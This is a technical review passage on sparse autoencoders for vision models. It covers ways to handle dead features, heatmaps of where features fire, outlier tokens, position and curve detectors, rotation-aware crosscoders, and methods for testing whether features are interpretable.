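Resampling replaces dead features during training. The procedure in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws a random training vector for each feature that has not fired. It scales that vector's reconstruction error to length one and uses the result as the feature's new decoder column. The new encoder row is the same direction multiplied by 0.1, and the encoder bias is reset to zero. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, the new feature fires on its vector at a tenth of the strength needed to remove the error. This is enough for a ReLU SAE to start training the feature, but under TopK the activation might be too weak to rank among the largest. Because the vectors are drawn at random, some new features start from vectors that the SAE already reconstructs well. Bricken and colleagues instead resampled towards directions with high reconstruction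 error.

Ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed in 2024, leave dead features in place and give them an artificial training signal. The method computes a reconstruction from the dead features and backpropagates the reconstruction error into them. Fry used it for CLIP dictionaries, as did Joseph and colleagues.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues gives dead features the job of predicting what the active features missed. In the residual replacement study, the target is the error $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, and the loss is

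$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\epsilon - W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}\|^2$$

Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the 256 largest activations among the dead features and $\alpha$ is 1/32. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a version that treats $\epsilon$ as fixed, so the second term does not train the features that produced the main reconstruction. At the recorded checkpoints, at most 3 of 16,384 features were dead.

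However, the residual replacement study computes $z_{\text{dead}}$ after a ReLU, so a feature with a negative $z_i$ on every input stays at zero and gets no gradient. This fits Simon and colleagues' finding that the auxiliary loss speeds up the recovery of features that TopK kept excluding, but not of those that the ReLU set to zero. The latter recover only once $b_{\text{dec}}$ approaches the mean. In experiments on artificial activations with a high $\gamma$, this took so long that 75% to 90% of the features were still dead after two million steps.

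Subtracting the mean activation before training removes a cause of dead features. It reduced dead features at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, with no auxiliary loss. A few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, kept some dead features because nearly all the variance in their activations lay in a few directions. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction removed those dead features too. Mean subtraction takes almost no compute, so it is a sensible default for vision models as well.

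The starting weights also matter. For the *Prisma* dictionaries, Joseph and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then trained the two separately, whereas Bozoukov kept them tied throughout. In both cases, a feature starts by responding to the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so it is more likely to be useful when it first fires. But even a tied feature gets no gradient if its $z_i$ is negative on every input, so tying may prevent some features from dying but cannot revive them.

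Jacquier and colleagues also use a penalty that shrinks activations TopK did not select, which can kill features if applied too broadly. They normally apply it only to features that TopK selected for at least one vector in the batch, because the remaining features have no reconstruction gradient to counteract the penalty. When they removed this restriction on CLIP with $k = 32$ and the Open Images dataset, dead features rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

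### Dead, rare and dense features

A feature that did not fire on a sample may be truly dead or only rare. Suppose it fires on a fraction $q$ of all vectors. In a sample of $n$ independent vectors, the expected number of firings is $nq$, and the chance of seeing none is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

A feature that fires on average once per million vectors would probably count as dead in a sample of CLS tokens from ImageNet's validation set, but alive in a sample of patch tokens from the same images. The 50,000 images give 50,000 CLS tokens, so the expected number of firings is 0.05 and the chance of missing the feature is 95%. With 196 patches per image, they give 9.8 million patch tokens, so the feature should fire about ten times and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 18,000.

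However, patches from the same image are not independent. If the feature always fires on ten neighbouring patches together, the 9.8 million tokens should contain about one such group on average, and there is a 38% chance that they contain none. The number of images can therefore matter more than the number of patches for rare features.

Researchers also use different definitions:

| Source | Definition |
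|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | dead: not selected on the last 10 million vectors |
| Jacquier and colleagues | dead: never active on the test set |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | almost dead: fires on less than 1 vector in 10 million |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | dense: fires on more than 1% of vectors |

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and warns that counting over a single batch often mislabels rare features as dead.

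On ImageNet, *From Activation to Intervention* found 55 dead and 166 almost-dead features for DINOv3, and 231 and 600 for SigLIP 2. On its three smaller datasets, of birds and cars, the dead and almost-dead counts were identical. We would expect this from samples of fewer than 10 million tokens, because a single firing then puts a feature above the almost-dead threshold. The smaller datasets may have had rare features, but the samples were too small to identify them as rare.

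Dense features fire so often that their images may have little in common. *From Activation to Intervention* found 363 to 544 of them in each dictionary, and on most of its datasets they far outnumbered dead features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) set a higher limit and excluded from its study with human participants any feature that fired on more than 10% of patches. This removed about 7 to 90 candidate features per model. In the residual replacement study, features in the transformers' middle layers often fell into two separate groups, one that fired often and one that fired selectively.

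### Counts from vision transformers

Fry's CLS dictionary had no dead features, since each fired at least once on a sample of 524,288 images. But most features belonged to the rarely firing cluster, where they had low activations and fired on images with no common subject. The features in this cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, so Fry concluded that they represented a single feature. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar cluster in a language model.

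In the smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, Fry found one image that activated 6,458 of them, or 39%, although the average L0 was about 26, as in the larger dictionary. Such images can be hard to detect from the average, because if one image in a thousand activated that many features, it would add only about 6.5 to L0. The cluster therefore consists mostly of copies that fire together, and there are far fewer distinct features than live ones.

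Fry suspects that ImageNet is too narrow for such a large dictionary, since 118 of its 1,000 classes are dogs. Ghost gradients may also have contributed, because they train all the dead features on the same reconstruction error, which could push them towards the same direction. Retraining without ghost gradients would test this.

The *Prisma* tables show why the share of live features needs to be read together with L0. All the dictionaries below have 49,152 features and an L1 penalty, and were trained on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32:

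| Layer | Patch λ | Patch L0 | Patch features alive | CLS L0 | CLS features alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 989 | 100% | 935 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 758 | 45% | 314 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1,008 | 98% | 712 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,007 | 100% | 424 | 29% |
| 9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 855 | 85% | 522 | 94% |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 89 | 100% | 534 | 100% |
| 11 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 829 | 56% | 386 | 100% |

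In nine of the twelve patch dictionaries, more than 90% of the features were alive. Most of these nine are the barely penalised dictionaries mentioned earlier, so it is unsurprising that most of their features fire. Outside layer 10, the nine had an L0 between 758 and 1,008. The average firing rate of a feature is L0 divided by the number of features, which is about 2% at layer 0, so the average feature there is dense by the 1% standard. Layer 10 had a much stronger penalty and still no dead features, but its dictionary explained only 72% of the variance, compared with 99% in the other layers.

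The early CLS dictionaries have the opposite pattern, with only about 1,250 features alive at layer 2 and an average of 712 of them firing on each image. Early CLS tokens vary so little that 49,152 features have little to describe. Training data were also scarce, with one CLS token per image, or about 26 tokens per feature. Even with TopK and $k = 64$, only 5.5% of the features at layer 2 were alive, so the weak L1 penalty was not the main cause.

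Joseph and colleagues argue that CLS tokens need more features in deeper layers while patches need fewer, as information moves from the patches to the CLS token. The CLS figures support the claim about CLS tokens, but the patch figures are less clear because the share of live features is low at layer 1, high through the middle layers and back to 100% at layer 10. The penalty also differs between layers by a factor of up to 100 million, and *Prisma* doesn't give the sample size or threshold behind the percentages.

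Colin and colleagues show that a sparse code can have few dead features. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 38$ and an expansion factor of 10 on the final representations of six vision transformers. No features were dead for the supervised Base model, DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP. The share of dead features was 1.0% for the supervised Small model and 2.5% for CLIP, or about 190 of CLIP's 7,680 features. Training these SAEs was a much easier task than training *Prisma*'s CLS dictionaries, because each training image supplied 196 patch tokens, which gave the CLIP SAE about 33,000 vectors per feature.

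Colin and colleagues found no dead features in DINOv3, while Simon and colleagues list it among the models with the highest rates of dead features. Colin and colleagues used the last layer and Simon and colleagues a middle one, and $\gamma$ can vary greatly between layers of the same model. A rate of dead features therefore applies to one layer and one training recipe rather than to a whole network.

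### Convolutional feature maps

Few published studies report the share of dead features in dictionaries trained on convolutional feature maps. A matched study of CLIP models found dead features in its ResNet dictionary, but Gorton gives no rate for any of the five InceptionV1 dictionaries and says only that one change to the training set-up "seemed to help avoid dead neurons".

Few features may be dead at the start of training on InceptionV1, because its channels come out of a ReLU and can't be negative. If a channel fires at a fraction $p$ of positions, its mean is at most $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times its standard deviation. When no channel fires at more than half the positions, $\gamma$ can't exceed 1, and the formula of Simon and colleagues then predicts that the ReLU silences almost no features. This inference applies only to the start of training, and the L1 penalty could still kill features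 later. Firing rates should be measured on uniformly sampled positions, since sampling by magnitude distorts them.

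## Reading where a feature fires in the image

An SAE trained on grid positions or patch tokens gives every feature one activation per position, so researchers can map where in an image a feature fires. They often name the feature after whatever lies under the brightest part of the map. This is usually reliable in an early convolutional layer, but in a late transformer layer the brightest patch can be a piece of floor that has little to do with why the feature fired.

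### One curve on two grids

To draw a heatmap of feature $i$, a researcher enlarges its grid of activations $f_i(p)$ to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells. For example, a photograph 224 pixels wide might contain a small curve centred 84 pixels from the top and 116 from the left. On mixed3b's 28×28 grid, each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels, so a feature that detects the curve should be strongest near row 10 and column 14, counting from zero. On a 7×7 grid, each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, and the curve falls in row 2 and column 3. Interpolation turns that cell into a smooth blob that peaks 80 pixels down and 112 across. The curve could be up to 16 pixels from the peak in each direction, so the blob looks more precise than it is.

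The area under a cell is also much smaller than the area that can influence it:

| | InceptionV1 mixed3b | InceptionV1 mixed5b | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 28×28 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| Pixels under one cell | 8×8 | 32×32 | 32×32 |
| Pixels that can influence it | 91×91 | the whole image | the whole image |

In mixed3b, the activation can depend only on 8,281 pixels, about 129 times as many as the cell covers, whatever the filters have learned. By mixed5b, the receptive field is 715 pixels wide and covers the whole image, so the activation could depend on any pixel. Luo and colleagues found that influence still tends to concentrate near the centre of a receptive field, so a mixed5b map is probably a fair guide to location. A transformer has no such tendency built in, so a distant patch can matter more than the patch where the feature fires. But the residual stream carries each patch's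 own content forward, which may be why many transformer maps still line up with objects.

### Moving the image

Let $T_s I$ be the image $I$ moved $s$ pixels to the right, and let $f_i(r, c; I)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at row $r$ and column $c$. In mixed3b, away from the borders,

$$f_i(r, c;\, T_8 I) = f_i(r, c-1;\, I)$$

A move of 8 pixels in the image shifts the response by exactly one column. In the example, the curve's response moves from column 14 to column 15 at the same strength.

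Padding and stride limit this symmetry. Only about the central 17 by 17 positions in mixed3b have receptive fields that lie entirely inside the image. The receptive fields of the others, nearly two thirds of the grid, include some of the zero padding, though mostly at their edges, where influence is weak. The equation also fails for a shift of 3 or 5 pixels, because the strided layers then sample different points. Only one of the 64 combinations of horizontal and vertical offsets within a cell keeps the sampling aligned, and on a 7×7 grid only one of 1,024 does.

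In a vision transformer, the equation fails even when the image moves by exactly one patch. Each patch's pixels move intact to the next position, where they get a different position embedding and attention combines them with a slightly different set of patches. A shift of less than one patch also changes what each patch contains. The first-layer corner feature described earlier stops firing when the corner is split between patches, so shifting the image by a few pixels can remove its activation from the map.

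### PatchSAE

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built their method, PatchSAE, around heatmaps. They trained an L1 dictionary of 49,152 features on all the tokens from the second-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. To show where a feature fires, they multiply each image patch by the feature's activation there, which darkens the patches where it doesn't fire. A hen feature lights up the bird in two pictures of different styles, while features for yellow and for netting each appear in only one of them. Another feature responds to the printed word "MILK".

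They also turn each map into a single number for the image. With $h_j$ for the activation on token $j$ and $\tau$ for a small threshold, the number is

$$a = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[h_j > \tau]$$

This counts the patches on which the feature is active, so it measures area more than strength. A feature that fires at strength 10 on two patches of a dog's nose scores 2, and one that fires weakly on forty patches of grass scores 40. Adding up these counts over all images of a class shows which features are most typical of that class.

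The features most typical of each class matter to CLIP's predictions. Passing every token through the dictionary lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%. Removing these features lowered it much further, while removing the same number of random features, or of features common across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large. The dataset-wide features are a better control than the random ones because they are active in the images tested.

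Lim and colleagues used the method to study MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens while CLIP's weights stay fixed. On half of the classes in a flower dataset, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88%, yet the features most typical of each class barely changed. They conclude that adaptation mostly changes which classes the existing features count towards. EuroSAT's satellite images were an exception, with about four newly prominent features per class. The counts support their conclusion only in part, because they don't reflect how strongly a feature fires on a patch.

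### Outlier tokens

The location where a feature fires is most clearly misleading for outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large norms that tend to appear in plain backgrounds. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined them mainly in DINOv2 and found them on patches that closely resemble their four neighbours. Simple models trained on the tokens were worse at recovering a patch's position and pixels from outliers than from ordinary tokens, but better at classifying the whole image from outliers. The transformer probably reuses patches that add little information to store information about the whole image.

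The proposed remedy was to train the model with register tokens, which can hold such information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by identifying the neurons that create the high norms and editing their activations, which removes the outliers from the image patches.

Studies define outlier tokens differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, which finds outliers even in a model whose norms are all similar. Ro and colleagues instead looked at each model's distribution of norms and chose a cutoff, 60 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 100 for the two Large CLIP models. With a cutoff, an image can have no outliers, but researchers must judge where the unusual norms begin.

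### The contextual dependency score

Ro and colleagues tested whether features stay in place when their surroundings change slightly. For ViT-B/16, they enlarged an image to 240 by 240 pixels and took two 224 by 224 crops, one from the top left corner and one from the bottom right. The crops are offset by one patch in each direction and share a 13 by 13 block of patches with identical pixels. If a feature's activation on a shared patch differs between the crops, the cause must be the position embeddings or the strips of image that only one crop contains.

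For each feature, they take the five ImageNet validation images that activate it most and compute its map on the shared block for both crops. They divide each map by its sum, so that the two can be compared as distributions, and compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them. This is the smallest average distance, in patches, that the activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. With $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ for the normalised maps of image $m$, and a shared block $q$ patches wide, the contextual dependency score is

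$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5\,q\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

For ViT-B/16, $q\sqrt{2}$ is 18.4. Some simple cases show the scale:

| Feature's behaviour | Distance moved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the same dog's nose | 0 | 0 |
| Always fires on the same row of the grid | 1 | 0.05 |
| Always fires on the same grid position | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| Jumps 3 columns and 4 rows | 5 | 0.27 |

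If the crops were offset by 8 pixels, a mixed3b feature that fired only in the interior of the grid would score zero by construction, because its activations would be identical across the crops.

In all three CLIP models, most features form a large peak at low scores, and smaller peaks appear at high ones. Ro and colleagues separated the groups at 0.14 for ViT-B/16, 0.20 for ViT-L/14 and 0.13 for a version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. These thresholds correspond to average moves of 2.6, 4.2 and 4.2 patches. The high-score group contains 29%, 15% and 32% of the features respectively. The groups respond very differently to outlier tokens:

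| Model | High-score group: ordinary tokens | High-score group: outliers | Low-score group: ordinary tokens | Low-score group: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.7 | 171.6 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 8.9 | 173.7 | 50.9 | 89.3 |

The entries are average activations. On ViT-B/16, the high-score group is 50 times as active on outliers as on ordinary tokens. The map of a high-score feature is therefore likely to show where the outlier tokens are, and a slightly different crop of the image can move them. The 336-pixel model is a partial exception, because its low-score features are also more active on outliers. Ro and colleagues suggest that these low-score features are local features for plain backgrounds, where outliers tend to appear.

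They also measured how far the CLS token's attention to each kind of patch moves between the crops. For ViT-B/16, the distance was 5.4 patches for outliers and 2.5 for ordinary tokens. Outliers also moved much more than ordinary tokens in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a supervised vision transformer. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because an image has few outliers. If attention is split evenly between two tokens and one of them jumps 8 patches, the distance is 4, while a similar jump by one of 150 ordinary tokens would barely change it.

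Ro and colleagues take low scores to mean that a feature uses local evidence and high scores to mean that it uses evidence from the whole image. But the score only measures whether the activation moves. A feature tied to a row or grid position would score low even though it describes nothing in the image, and so would a feature that gathered evidence from the whole image but always fired on the subject's face.

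The removal experiments give the interpretation some independent support. One experiment used a linear classifier to label each pixel of a scene from ViT-B/16's patch tokens. Its overlap score fell from 25.9 to 11.7 without the low-score features, but was 26.0 without the high-score features. However, the low-score features supply about 95% of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing them leaves little of those tokens to classify. A better control would remove random features with the same total activation. The image classification result from the 336-pixel model is more informative. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.9% without the low-score features, so what remained must contain a good deal of information about the whole image.

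### When the evidence is somewhere else

Even a stable map can highlight a patch that isn't the main cause of the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature in a Large CLIP model that they call "Despair". In one image it fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, but the activation comes mainly from spilled pills elsewhere. In their examples, the feature fires only when pills and a frowning face appear together. Someone who labelled it from the brightest patch might call it a floor feature.

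They find the evidence by tracing an activation backwards through the SAE and the transformer, dividing credit for it at each step until every input patch has a share. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field, but it describes one activation in one image, unlike the regions Luo and colleagues measured.

Han and colleagues checked these maps by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original in order of importance, recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. At every layer shown, it returned faster when they ranked patches by traced credit than when they ranked them by activation. The difference was small for features whose activation and evidence lie in the same place. This shows that a heatmap of activations is a worse guide than traced credit to what causes an activation, though a mostly blank image is unlike anything CLIP was trained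 on, and the feature may respond differently to such images.

In masking, a researcher hides the bright patches, runs the network again and checks whether the feature still fires at the same position. If it does, most of the evidence must be elsewhere, and hiding other regions one at a time can locate it. This search has to cover the whole image in a transformer, but only the 91-pixel receptive field in mixed3b, because pixels outside that field can't change the activation. Replacing the hidden region with blurred pixels or part of another photograph helps to check that the feature isn't responding to the mask itself.

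Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only features whose strongest activations and evidence lay in different places fired on the CLS token, which has no place in the image. The share of such features rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where they included "knight in armour" and "three". This is close to the 15% of ViT-L/14 features with high contextual dependency scores, but the two studies used differently trained CLIP models and different criteria. With 100 features per layer, the 14% could also easily be off by several points.

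A map with the right location still leaves open what the feature represents there. *From Activation to Intervention* gives examples of features that fire on nearly the same regions of the same bird photographs, one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. To distinguish them, it changes a feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$ on the patches where it is strongest:

$$x_p' = x_p + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(p)\, d_i$$

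A separate decoder then turns the edited patch tokens back into an image, so people can compare versions with more and less of the feature. The study tested whether this helps by asking a language model which of two new images activates a feature more, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. For DINOv3 on a bird dataset, accuracy was 66.3% with only the strongest examples and heatmaps, and 68.2% with the edited images added. Adding images on which the feature is weak helped more, raising accuracy to 73.0%. On ImageNet, the edited images lowered accuracy for DINOv3 from 74.7% to 71.4%. The edits can help with fine distinctions, but ordinary photographs on which the feature is weak are easier to add and help more reliably.

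### Features for position

To identify the features that are tied to a row, column or patch, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature fires. Let $q_p$ be the fraction of images in which the feature fires at position $p$, $q$ its average over all positions and $N$ the number of patches. The measure is the mutual information

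$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\Big[q_p\log\frac{q_p}{q} + (1-q_p)\log\frac{1-q_p}{1-q}\Big]$$

and a feature counts as a position detector if $I$ exceeds 0.05. Together, the detectors found in a supervised vision transformer cover the entire grid.

This threshold favours features that cover several patches. On a 14×14 grid, a feature that always fires on one row and nowhere else scores 0.26, but one that always fires on a single patch scores 0.03 and fails. The measure can also pick up content, because the content of photographs varies with position, as the higher L0 near the centre for CLIP's patch tokens suggests. A sky feature that fires on 40% of patches in the upper half and 5% in the lower half scores about 0.10 and would pass. The study reports a clear gap between the position detectors and other features, so such cases may be rare. Shifting the image would tell the two apart, since a sky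 feature would follow the sky and a position detector would stay on the same part of the grid.

Later layers combine position with content. The study traced one feature, which fires on the left side of objects, back to several position detectors in earlier layers. Bozoukov's features for animals on one side of the picture look similar, although InceptionV1's only source of position information is its padding.

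### Curves in both networks

The same study found curve detectors in the early layers of the supervised transformer. It adapted the tuning test used on InceptionV1, drawing a curve in every patch and recording each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each detector responds most strongly to one orientation, as in mixed3b, and together they cover all orientations.

The networks also seem to build curves in similar ways. One transformer feature for the upper half of a curve draws on line and curve detectors in the layers before it, and those draw on colour contrasts. The Circuits project had described similar steps in InceptionV1, from contrasts to lines to curves. The residual replacement study found comparable circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP.

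However, the tuning test can't show whether a transformer's detector works everywhere in the image. Taking the highest activation over all patches gives the same plot for a feature that detects a curve in any patch and for one that detects it in only one. A convolutional curve detector works across the grid because it applies the same filters at every position. A transformer has to learn to do this, and position embeddings could interfere. The test also uses curves small enough to fit in one patch, whereas a mixed3b detector can respond to curves up to 91 pixels across. Plotting each patch separately and testing curves that cross patch borders would make the comparison much stronger.

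### Rotations and group crosscoders

Convolution builds in symmetry under shifts but not under rotations. An ordinary SAE represents curve detectors for different orientations as separate features, without indicating that they are related.

Gorton connected such features with a group crosscoder. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors from one shared code. Gorton applied 32 transformations to each image, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a reflection. The encoder receives the mixed3b vector $x_0$ from one point in the original image. The decoder predicts the vectors at the matching point in all 32 versions:

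$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g}\|x_g - \hat{x}_g\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\|D_i\|$$

$x_g$ is the vector after transformation $g$, and $D_i$, the dictionary entry for feature $i$, has one block of channels for each transformation. Gorton sampled points only from a circle in the middle of the grid, because rotation would move the corners outside the image.

A feature's blocks show its symmetry. With only quarter turns, a curve feature would have four different blocks, $(a, b, c, d)$, and the same curve turned by 90 degrees would have $(b, c, d, a)$. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so its blocks would repeat as $(a, b, a, b)$. Gorton found this pattern in the trained crosscoder, where a line feature's blocks repeated after 180 degrees and a curve feature's blocks repeated only after 360.

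To find families, Gorton measured the similarity of two features after trying every transformation of one of them:

$$S_{ij} = \max_g \cos(D_i,\, g D_j)$$

In a two-dimensional plot based on these similarities, the features formed clear clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits project had identified by hand. One cluster ran gradually from angular corners to rounded dents. Features from an ordinary SAE on mixed3b formed much less distinct groups.

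Part of this advantage comes from the similarity measure, which scores rotated copies as nearly identical. The plot for the ordinary SAE used plain cosine similarity, which keeps curves with different orientations apart. Gorton judged the clusters by eye and gave no score for how well they match the known families. A fairer comparison would run the ordinary SAE on the rotated images and match features whose activations agree after a rotation. Gorton worked on a version of this before the crosscoder but reported no results from it.

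## Testing whether the features are interpretable

People named most of the features described so far by looking at a few images and noticing what they had in common. More demanding tests don't always confirm these first impressions. In a study of six vision transformers, participants were most confident about the meaning of DINOv2's features but worst at predicting where those features would fire.

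### Images that activate the feature

The easiest test is to look at the images that activate a feature most. Suppose a feature fires on 500 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. 20 are photographs of koalas, which activate it at strength 10, and 480 are photographs of grey carpet, which activate it at strength 2.5. Koalas make up only 4% of the images on which the feature fires and 14% of its total activation, but most people would call it a koala feature because its 16 strongest images all show koalas.

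Starting from images of a chosen concept can also mislead. Stevens and colleagues matched a DINOv2 feature to Brazil, but the images that activated it most strongly turned out to show lamps. Checking in both directions, from concept to feature and from feature to its strongest images, takes little time and rules out many wrong names.

Gorton's method draws examples from ten equal intervals of strength, so it would reveal the carpet, which falls in the third interval at strength 2.5. Bricken and colleagues sampled in a similar way when they compared SAE features with neurons in a language model. One of them rated 162 features and neurons and found the features much easier to interpret.

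Even so, such examples only include images on which the feature fires, so a feature that responds to a third of dog snouts would look just like one that responds to all of them. Finding the snouts it misses requires pictures of snouts chosen without looking at the feature's activations.

### Synthetic stimuli

Drawn images can reveal such misses because the researcher knows what each one contains. In the tests on mixed3b, Gorton knew the orientation and radius of every curve, so the plots show which curves activate a feature and which do not. The drawings also leave out the objects that usually accompany curves in photographs.

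This test only works for properties that someone can draw and has thought to vary. A similar plot would be hard to make for Fry's feature for the 1950s. A feature that passes might also respond to something in photographs that the drawings lack.

Feature visualisation uses an optimiser to find the image, so nobody has to guess which property to vary, but the result can be hard for people to interpret. In a 2021 study by Judy Borowski and colleagues, participants predicted the responses of InceptionV1's neurons better from natural images than from feature visualisations.

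### An automated score for CLIP's features

Inspecting tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead score each feature by how much the images that activate it resemble one another. A separate image encoder turns every image into an embedding, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations $a_n$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by both activations:

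$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}, \qquad \text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a feature fires on two koalas, at 1 and 0.8, and on one carpet, at 0.2. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.05 to the carpet, the score is 0.64. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A feature that fires on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, so the published scores must come from the weighted average that the text describes.)

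Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLS tokens from a Large CLIP model, with BatchTopK and $k = 20$. They also tried a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own. With DINOv2 supplying the embeddings, the scores for CLIP's final output were:

| Units | Expansion factor | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own coordinates | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
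| BatchTopK features | 1 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| BatchTopK features | 4 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK features | 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka features | 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Matryoshka features | 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka features | 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best scores, which favour large dictionaries because the best of 49,152 features will usually score higher than the best of 768. The mean scores are more informative and peak at a moderate dictionary size. A feature scores 1.00 only if all the images it fires on have practically identical embeddings, so a feature with that score may be one that fires on two near-duplicate photographs.

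The low scores of CLIP's own coordinates, which Pach and colleagues call neurons, are weak evidence about what those coordinates respond to, because a coordinate is rarely zero. If its values follow a bell curve, the rescaling puts a typical image near 0.5 and an image three standard deviations above the mean at about 0.86. The strongest images therefore get less than twice the weight of a typical one, and the score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so only the images on which it fires affect its score. Part of the gap in scores between SAE features and coordinates therefore reflects how often each is active. Scoring both on the 16 images that activate them most strongly would remove this effect.

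The score also depends on which images the encoder embeds close together. Two photographs that share only a curve or a colour will probably have dissimilar embeddings, so a good curve detector could score near zero. This may be why the mean scores at layer 11 were only 0.03 to 0.06. This dependence on the encoder also makes the score unsuitable for early layers of InceptionV1.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. For 1,000 pairs of units, 71 annotators looked at the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and chose the set that seemed "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 56% of cases when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and in over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. In the table, features and coordinates differ by 0.1 to 0.2 on average, and at gaps of that size people agreed with the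 score about two-thirds of the time. This check has the same weakness as the koala example, because the annotators saw only the images with the strongest activations.

Another experiment tested whether the images that activate a feature most strongly match its effect on a model's output. Pach and colleagues showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a chatbot that receives its image tokens from CLIP. They set one feature to a high value on every token and asked for a one-word description. Over 1,000 features, the average similarity between the word and the feature's strongest images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet photographs score 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the right one. The strongest images are a useful guide to what these features do, at least at high activations.

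*MonoLoss* (2026) argues that reconstruction and sparsity encourage single-meaning features only indirectly, and proposes a training objective that does so directly. Researchers who train a dictionary to score well on one measure will need to test it with another.

### Neurons and dictionary directions in convolutional networks

Experiments with human participants have mostly tested neurons with a two-choice question. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines the unit's score as the percentage of participants who choose correctly. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) automates the choice, and the automated scores correlate strongly with human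 ones.

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) uses this question to compare neurons with dictionary directions in ResNet50, a convolutional network. Its revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), applies the same question to a second convolutional network, VGG16, in the last of three experiments.

The dictionaries come from CRAFT, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), and not from SAEs. NMF approximates a matrix of non-negative activations $A$, with one row per input, as

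$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions and $U$ says how much of each direction every input contains. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from them and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each comparison therefore pairs a neuron with the commonest pattern among its own top images. The ResNet50 sample started from 80 neurons spread over 43 layers.

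Of 481 people recruited, 392 passed the quality checks. Each answered 40 questions, either about neurons or about dictionary directions:

| Experiment | Participants | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original question | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched object classes | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched object classes | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

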